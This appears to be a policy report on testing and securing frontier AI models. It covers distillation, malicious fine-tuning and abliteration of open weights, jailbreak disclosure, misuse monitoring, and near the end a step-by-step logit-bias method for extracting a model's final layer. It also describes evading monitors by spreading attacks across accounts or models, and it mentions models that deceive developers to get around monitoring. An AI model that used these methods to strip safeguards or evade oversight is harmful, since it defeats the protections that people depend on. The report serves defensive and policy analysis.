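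Theft of a closed model also matters less if an open model can already do the same things. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between the best open and closed models at 4 to 7 months in the middle of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Someone who stole the best closed model would get its abilities that much earlier, while defenders are still preparing for them.

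### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way, often through resellers that hide who is asking. The agencies alleged that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it then published. China rejected the accusations, according to the Associated Press (2026).

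If the allegation is right, a copier can use a hosted model's answers to train an open-weight model. The copy does not come with the original's filters or account checks, and according to a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols. Tests of the original's safeguards therefore don't show how well the copy's safeguards work, so the copy needs its own tests. Distillation is still a weaker threat than theft for most purposes, because the copier gets only what the answers contain and has to pay for training.

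The advisory's remedies could also spoil black-box tests. The advisory recommends that American companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. An evaluator running thousands of automated requests from a new account would look much like a distiller. Testers who rely on ordinary commercial access should get written confirmation that the developer has exempted their accounts, or they may measure a deliberately worsened model.

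### Why prompts are the wrong test for published weights

Publication gives everyone what theft gives one attacker. As AISI points out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Only what training has built into the model remains, and refusal training is often easy to undo. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals and removes it. After one person has done this and posted the result, others can download a version that no longer refuses. (Large models do limit who can take part. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte each they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far beyond a home computer's memory.)

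A test that counts how often the released version refuses harmful prompts therefore measures a safeguard that a serious attacker will remove. It shows how easily a casual user could misuse the model, but not what the model could do without the refusals or after further training.

Developers nevertheless relied on prompt-based tests for years. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 after testing its safety mainly with prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points to the same weakness in the 2024 releases of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers estimated possible harms by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts.

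The lack of monitoring also makes repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated company network cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the attacker would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a tester who made ten attempts would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes. On a real network, though, dozens of failed attempts might alert the defenders.

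### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to do what an attacker might do to the model after release. They imagined an attacker with good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

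They called their method malicious fine-tuning, and it had two stages:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, they taught it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and security tools.

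Testing only the released version could be misleading. On a biology test with long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with models that attackers could already use. They mainly compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, the point at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5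 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but usually by a small margin.

The training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. Every version scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges.

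OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. The training data was small and the tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get further. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI also chose the attacks, the measure and the threshold for a product it wanted to release, so the result would have been more convincing if it had come from an outside team with the same access.

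Comparing each new model only with existing ones lets small increases in risk add up, a problem Wallace and colleagues also raise. If every new open-weight model may score up to 3 points higher than the best one already available, ten releases can raise the best score by 30 points, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own release added little. Testers therefore need a fixed limit as well as the comparison. They must also allow for better training methods, which an attacker can apply to the same weights two years later.

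### Can developers remove the dangerous knowledge?

Fine-tuning would have less to bring out of a published model that had never learned how to make a weapon. Most attempts to achieve this alter a model after its main training, and their reported results have often been overstated. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for testing 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, papers on new defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred steps. Some attacks need no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that current safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in the model, and that abliteration, or just writing the first words of the model's answer, may bring it out.

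O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the knowledge from the training data instead. They listed terms connected with dangerous biology and checked every document for them. The strictest filter deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 percent of the main dataset. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

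The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects but much worse on hazardous biology. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood. Training on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either.

This is the strongest result for any defence described here, but the attack was small, taking 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, it cost about $100. The attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could spend ten thousand times as much. O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. Their harmless stand-in for dangerous data, a set of biology documents and test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That difficulty should stop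 many amateurs, but it is less likely to stop a state with its own biologists.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, but no combination of defences withstood it when the model was also fine-tuned. The danger may be limited when the passage is easy to find, since an attacker could read it without a model. Even so, testers should fine-tune an open-weight model and then give it documents and a search tool, because an attacker would do the same.

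OpenAI had less success with milder filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training and removed some hazardous text, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data had not been cut this way. This is probably because a model can still learn most of the subject from half of a large biology collection. A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge until someone tries to restore that knowledge.

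### How CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models

CAISI's published evaluations show the gap between Chinese and American models narrowing. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, according to CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to one released four months earlier.

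These are some of the scores, in percent, from the GLM-5.2 assessment:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
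| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The first three columns show almost identical scores in science but differ on long practical tasks. A government that judged foreign models by written examinations would therefore badly underestimate the remaining gap.

The safeguard results depended just as much on the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it 10 agent tasks that involved building attacks, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

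CAISI acknowledges that these results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It had white-box access, since it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it used that access mostly to run a black-box test. It did not test a version with the refusals removed, and the assessment gives no results for malicious fine-tuning.

Retraining a model before testing it matters less for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build attacks, so removing its refusals would probably not have raised its hacking score much, and in the gpt-oss study extra training in hacking added little. CAISI's hacking scores are therefore likely to be a fair guide to what attackers can do, though newer models may gain more from such training. In biology, CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. A government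 worried about biological weapons would learn more by training away the refusals and running the tests that Wallace and colleagues used.

Timing is another difficulty. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint results on 23 July, after running only a selection of their hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. The agencies had little time and limited access before publication. Once the weights were public, they could download them and run any test they liked, but nobody could recall the weights if a test found a serious risk.

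### Should the American framework cover open models?

The framework the White House completed in August 2026 defines a covered frontier model as closed-source. It also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios.

One argument for leaving open-weight models out is that a voluntary scheme relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, so it has no influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Others fear that early restrictions would hold back American open models. A letter making this argument had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The exclusion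 may also help smaller companies catch up, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles.

Critics reply that the framework leaves out the models that worry Washington most, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Campus Technology argues that the distinction will become harder to defend as open models approach the hacking ability of closed ones. Both camps have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while several of the letter's signatories publish open ones or sell the chips that run them.

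The exclusion probably changes little for Chinese models, since their developers would not have volunteered and CAISI can test the weights once they are public. It hurts American developers who want a government test before they publish. Fortune reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. If they could, the government might catch a dangerous model before its developer published it, and taking part would still be voluntary. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies in August that they were considering including open-weight models.

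If they extend it, the present set-up would need to change. A hacking benchmark run on the finished model would miss capabilities that fine-tuning can bring out, and it would not cover biology, where the gpt-oss study found the largest difference between the released model and the version an attacker could make.

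## Can flaw reporting and monitoring after release make up for a shallower test?

Testers who have only a few days and black-box access will miss some flaws. That may do little harm if somebody notices each flaw, reports it and gets it fixed before an attacker uses it. Developers rely on this argument whenever they release a model with safeguards they know to be imperfect. Whether it holds depends on the order of four times:

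1. Discovery, when somebody other than an attacker notices the flaw.
2. Report, when the news reaches a person or body that can act on it.
3. Repair, when the flaw stops working or the developer withdraws the model.
4. Exploitation, when an attacker first causes harm with the flaw.

A flaw has to be found and dealt with before anyone exploits it. A deeper test can find the flaw before release, while good reporting and monitoring shorten the time between finding it and dealing with it.

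### One flaw from discovery to repair

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

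Within three days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower one. It got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government heard about it and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable for everyone, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use.

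Anthropic had to fix the flaw, but the report it received was poorly documented. The government's letter did not explain the security concern, and the evidence of the jailbreak was at first only verbal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

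The repair took more than two weeks, but attackers had at most three days to use the flaw because the model was suspended before the flaw was fixed. The ability to do this is the great advantage of a hosted service. But customers lost the model for nearly three weeks over a flaw that may not have been serious. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the jailbreak, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the flaw down. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published results that would let outsiders check.

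The company and the government had no shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could get it. The first two scores estimate the harm, and the last two estimate how soon attackers will exploit the jailbreak. A developer can repair a flaw carefully if it scores low on the last two, but may have to suspend the model at once if a dangerous jailbreak is already circulating online.

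### Where a finder can take a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately, submit it to a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), take it to a government body, or publish it.

| Route | Who hears first | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The developer | The people who can repair the flaw hear at once | The developer may not reply |
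| Bug bounty | The developer | Payment attracts skilled people | A secrecy agreement may keep the news from governments and other developers |
| Government body | Officials | Officials can warn several developers and likely victims | Officials may keep the finding secret or pass on too little detail |
| Publication | Everyone | The developer has to respond, and users can protect themselves | Attackers hear before the repair |

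In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

The leading developers are not much better at receiving jailbreak reports, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to submit them. Both companies ran bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but required a non-disclosure agreement that could stop the finder from discussing the flaw even after it was fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak and redacted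 evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated.

Anthropic's newer programme, which covers jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is more open. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure over Fable explains the difference more than the relative danger of hacking and weapons does.

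An attacker is more likely to be the first to act on a flaw when outsiders have no channel for reporting it. If 100 outsiders are equally likely to find the flaw, and 90 would report it and 10 would exploit it, the chance that the first finder is an attacker is 10 percent. If half of the honest finders give up because they have nowhere to report the flaw or refuse to sign an agreement, 45 reporters and 10 attackers remain, and the chance that the first person to act is an attacker rises to about 18 percent.

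A company needs more than a channel for receiving flaw reports. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warn that a company without sound procedures may mishandle reported bypasses, according to Professional Security. Developers also have reasons not to look too closely for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a written record of a dangerous flaw could help someone sue the company later, and that companies grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves.

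### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Software companies have had decades to work out how to handle such reports. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has collected vulnerability reports and coordinated fixes among the affected companies. The finder usually keeps the vulnerability secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the company prepares a patch, and then both can publish. Public databases give each vulnerability an identifying number and a severity score, so that everyone can tell which versions are affected and whether they have installed the fix.

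Relying on reporting and monitoring after release assumes that the flaws they uncover can be patched. In ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the old attack fails. Jailbreaks can't be fixed this way because the behaviour comes from billions of weights that also produce the model's useful answers. The developer can train the model to refuse the request or put a better filter in front of it, but neither covers every rewording, and both can block harmless requests. For example, Fable's new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

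Blocking 99 percent of attempts also doesn't fix a flaw the way a patch would. If one attempt in 100 still got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This may not matter in Fable's case, because Anthropic reports that the answers that get through lack enough detail to help an attacker, and so many blocked attempts would look suspicious. With the same filter and a more dangerous jailbreak, the developer would have to catch the attacker while the attempts were under way.

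Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, identify further differences. Software vulnerabilities usually belong to one product, but many attacks work on several companies' models, so it is unclear who should take charge of them. Outsiders can often inspect the vulnerable part of a program, but they may be unable to reproduce an attack on a model whose weights and training data are secret. Existing databases don't solve these problems. Only three of the nine AI incident collections that Bieringer and colleagues reviewed took direct submissions, and a draft standard form for such incidents has 29 fields but none for who the attacker was or what they could do.

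They conclude that AI needs its own independent body to oversee reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a third party, which would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and governments at the same time, and publish figures on how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing, but the proposal would solve a real problem with jailbreaks that work on several models. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers at MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026, may provide a first version. It sends reports about AI into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, but developers can still choose whether to respond.

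Hosted models have one advantage over conventional software, which is that a new filter protects every customer at once. When a company patches a conventional program, it must wait for customers to install the update, and some never do.

### When the model works as intended

Some of the most important discoveries are capabilities rather than flaws in the model. If testers find that a model can break into power stations, the model is working well, and the flaws that need repair are in the power stations.

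*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting "dual-use" abilities, which can help both attackers and defenders. The proposal is based loosely on how software flaws are disclosed and on interviews with 66 experts. A finder, such as a developer or an outside tester, reports the ability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator checks how urgent the report is and passes it to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order.

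O'Brien, Ee and colleagues argue that defenders will have the time they need only if attackers do not know about the ability or cannot get access to a model that has it. Attackers can learn about the ability from a demonstration on social media. They can get access to a model that has it if the weights are stolen or published, or if a rival developer trains a similar model.

In their worked example, a company notices partway through training that its new model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and warns the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find vulnerabilities so that operators can patch them. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but the country's attacks achieve very little.

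The example is hypothetical, and its timetable now seems optimistic because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely in hacking ability. A utility that needs a year to replace old equipment would still be exposed when anyone could download a comparable model. Defenders may need even longer in biology, because developing a new vaccine takes more work than updating software.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues also found reasons people might not report flaws. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, and employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could face prosecution for having it. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues' proposal built on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some test results, but Trump rescinded that order in 2025, as Ball and Frazier note.

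### Findings that stay secret

Ball and Frazier worry that developers often know what their models can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against those models. Classified tests can widen this gap. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a certain kind of hospital network, the developer and a few partners may hear about it while the hospitals do not, because few hospitals employ anyone with a security clearance.

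But a hospital can protect itself without seeing the finding if it knows which equipment to update and by when. Officials can often share that without revealing how a model performed on a secret test. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Officials could send update instructions through this clearinghouse, and Anthropic has said it will take part.

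The clearinghouse is for software, so it would not help a public health agency that needed to know about a biological risk. Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, so organisations that are slow to install an update may be in more danger after it is released.

Ball and Frazier suggest another route, in which CAISI tells CISA about a worrying model and CISA uses its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for help to states, local governments and businesses. This requires extra powers, which CISA can use only if its director finds that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the wide release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but a general increase in attackers' abilities may not count as a specific incident. Congress could remove the doubt by letting CISA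 act on a test result alone.

### What the law makes developers report

California's *SB 53* (2025) gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

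The difference between 15 days and 72 hours matters less than what counts as an incident. Both laws list the same four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk by the prospect of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
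- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The Fable jailbreak would probably not have qualified under either law, since nobody has reported any harm from it. More worryingly, if a foreign intelligence service quietly stole a model's weights or planted a backdoor in them, the incident would not qualify until somebody died or was injured or the harm reached the catastrophic threshold, and by then the best time to act would have passed.

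The reporting deadlines are also long compared with the time an attack can take. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through UK AISI's hardest simulated network took a little over five hours, so an attacker could finish and leave long before a 72-hour deadline. These laws are better suited to investigating an incident and preventing later ones than to stopping the first.

Large developers must also send both states a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give officials an earlier warning because they are due even if no harm has occurred. But they cover only the developer's own use of the model, not what customers might do with it.

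Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but they do not have to warn the organisations at risk. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries, with California's first due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Secrecy makes developers more willing to report candidly and keeps useful details from attackers, but a developer with a similar flaw in its own model might not hear about it for months.

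### What monitoring can catch

A developer that can spot misuse itself doesn't have to wait for a report. According to SC Media, Fable's system for catching harmful hacking requests first screens the model's activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on any request that was flagged. The developer therefore uses white-box access to monitor every conversation, even if outside testers never had it. When the system blocks a request, it passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

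Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Sean Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts hacking-related prompts into those it allows, those it monitors and those it blocks. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it has lost goodwill over this policy. If no older data survived, investigators who became suspicious of an account after three months could examine only the last 30 days of its activity.

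Monitoring is difficult because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 would be malicious, so a company that banned everyone it flagged would mostly ban innocent customers.

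Combining alarms from the same account helps a great deal. If errors were independent, a customer who has 100 harmless conversations in a month would have less than one chance in 10 million of setting off five false alarms. An attacker working from one account would set off five almost immediately. But errors are not independent for everyone. A security engineer whose job is to find vulnerabilities may set off the monitor every day, which is one reason developers also check who their customers are.

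Once a developer detects misuse, it can block the request, ban the account, limit how many requests a customer may send, restrict the model to approved partners or withdraw it. These measures work only on the developer's own service. The developer cannot see or stop a person who has already read a dangerous answer and carries on in a laboratory, or anyone running downloaded or stolen weights. An attacker can also divide a job among several companies' models, so that each company sees only a harmless part.

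Monitoring is particularly weak against backdoors. Developers monitor for customers who misuse the model, but the customer who triggers a backdoor is often its victim. If a coding model left subtle vulnerabilities in a ministry's software, the conversations would look like ordinary programming. If the ministry ran the model on an isolated government network, the developer could not see those conversations.

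### What government testers found in 2025

CAISI and UK AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the companies' safeguards in 2025, before and after release. These projects are the best public evidence of how testing, reporting and repair can work together.

CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, and it later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.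 OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI reporting it.

UK AISI spent months on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May. It received much more than a customer would:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal rules on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
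- the ability to have some protections, including account bans, switched off during tests

The testers met with OpenAI about once a week and attacked each improved version. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software or the way it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. Someone testing only the model would have missed one group of problems, which came from the way the product was set up and let harmful material pass in or out unchecked.

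Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI models with different levels of protection, from none to full, along with descriptions of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could also see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. With these scores, a tester can tell whether the last change brought a failed attack closer to success, which is hard to tell from a "blocked" message alone.

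The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic could patch some of the weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak exposed a problem with the design of the safeguards, so Anthropic restructured them. The companies' repairs ranged from a one-day fix to a redesign, and nobody could have known which repair a flaw would need before finding the flaw. A developer that plans to repair flaws after release should therefore allow time for a redesign.

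Neither company mentions giving the testers the model's activations or letting them fine-tune it. Detailed information about the filters seems to have been very useful for testing safeguards, even without white-box access to the model. No second team attacked the same systems with less information, so there is no measured comparison. The companies also wrote these accounts and chose what to include, although CAISI confirmed that its work had led to security improvements.

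By the end of the project with OpenAI, developing a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. UK AISI concluded that monitoring would probably notice a real attacker and lead to a ban. That is reasonable for an attacker with one account, but the testers worked with bans switched off, so they did not measure how far someone with many accounts would get. If developing an attack set off 500 alarms and OpenAI banned each account after five, the attacker would need 100 accounts. An amateur would probably give up, but a state could buy the accounts through resellers, as Chinese companies allegedly did to copy American models.

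### When monitoring can stand in for depth

The developer must host the model and keep the weights secure, because it cannot fix a missed flaw in a copy that someone else holds.

The harm must also build slowly enough for somebody to interrupt it. A fraudster who needs to send 100,000 messages may do little damage if the developer closes the account after the first 500. A network attack that takes five hours leaves time for an automatic block, but perhaps not for a person who reads the alarm the next morning. With biological weapons, a few good answers may be all an attacker needs, and the developer cannot take them back. Here a developer that has not finished testing can start with an overly strict filter and relax it later. Anthropic released Fable with a very broad biology classifier and refined it over several weeks, explaining that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks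 or months. Starting with a strict filter is sensible because most of its early mistakes then affect harmless users, but the approach still depends on the filter resisting jailbreaks.

The repair has to work, and testers can check this before release. They could give the developer a jailbreak it hasn't seen, time the repair, and try reworded versions of the attack. A company that needs three weeks to fix a practice flaw should not release a model on the assumption that it can fix a real one in a day. It should also decide in advance who can suspend the model while a repair is under way, since suspension may be the only protection that works immediately.

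Finally, news of a flaw has to reach the people who can act on it. For a jailbreak, that is the developer, and a staffed inbox may be enough. If a model has a new hacking ability, the operators of vulnerable networks also need to know, but they may need months to respond and may never see a classified result. If a model on an isolated government network has a backdoor, only the agency running it can watch for strange behaviour, and it may not know what to look for. A government in that position therefore has good reason to ask for the weights and training records before it installs the model.

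## What does deeper access cost, and can it be given safely?

Developers have reasons to hesitate when a government asks for weights and training records. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list information a company may want to keep secret, including its model's weights and architecture, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Some of this would be very valuable to competitors. By one estimate they cite, better designs and methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A company that learned 16 months' worth of a rival's improvements could therefore reach the same performance with about a quarter of the computing. Training data also brings legal risks, since it may contain personal information that European law protects, and a company that keeps its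 data secret is harder to sue over copyright.

Evaluators can leak secrets without copying any files. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another, and suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With such a rule, an evaluator could be a smaller risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to move to a competitor at once.

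Tests also produce lists of weaknesses, such as notes on which attacks beat a filter. These would be very useful to an attacker, and they can end up in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer that invites testers in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

Deeper access also takes staff time to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, agree contracts and answer questions. A longer test can delay the release, but developers can avoid some of the delay by letting evaluators test saved versions of the model while training continues.

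### What output scores give away

Even log-probabilities reveal something about a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could reconstruct one layer of a commercial model from its outputs.

At its last step, a model multiplies a list of h numbers, g, by a matrix of weights, W. The result is a list of scores, z, with one score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

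z = W g

The vocabulary is much larger than the list of numbers. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 columns of W, which an attacker can exploit in three steps:

1. Send more than h different prompts and record all the scores for each.
2. Count how many of the lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others would produce them. The count stops rising at h, which is the model's width.
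3. Factor the table of scores with a standard method called singular value decomposition. This gives W, except that an unknown h-by-h matrix still mixes its columns.

Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose. An attacker could push token i into the top five with a large bias B, then compare its log-probability yᵢ with that of a reference token R:

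zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each request reveals four scores this way, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests. These are the results for five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
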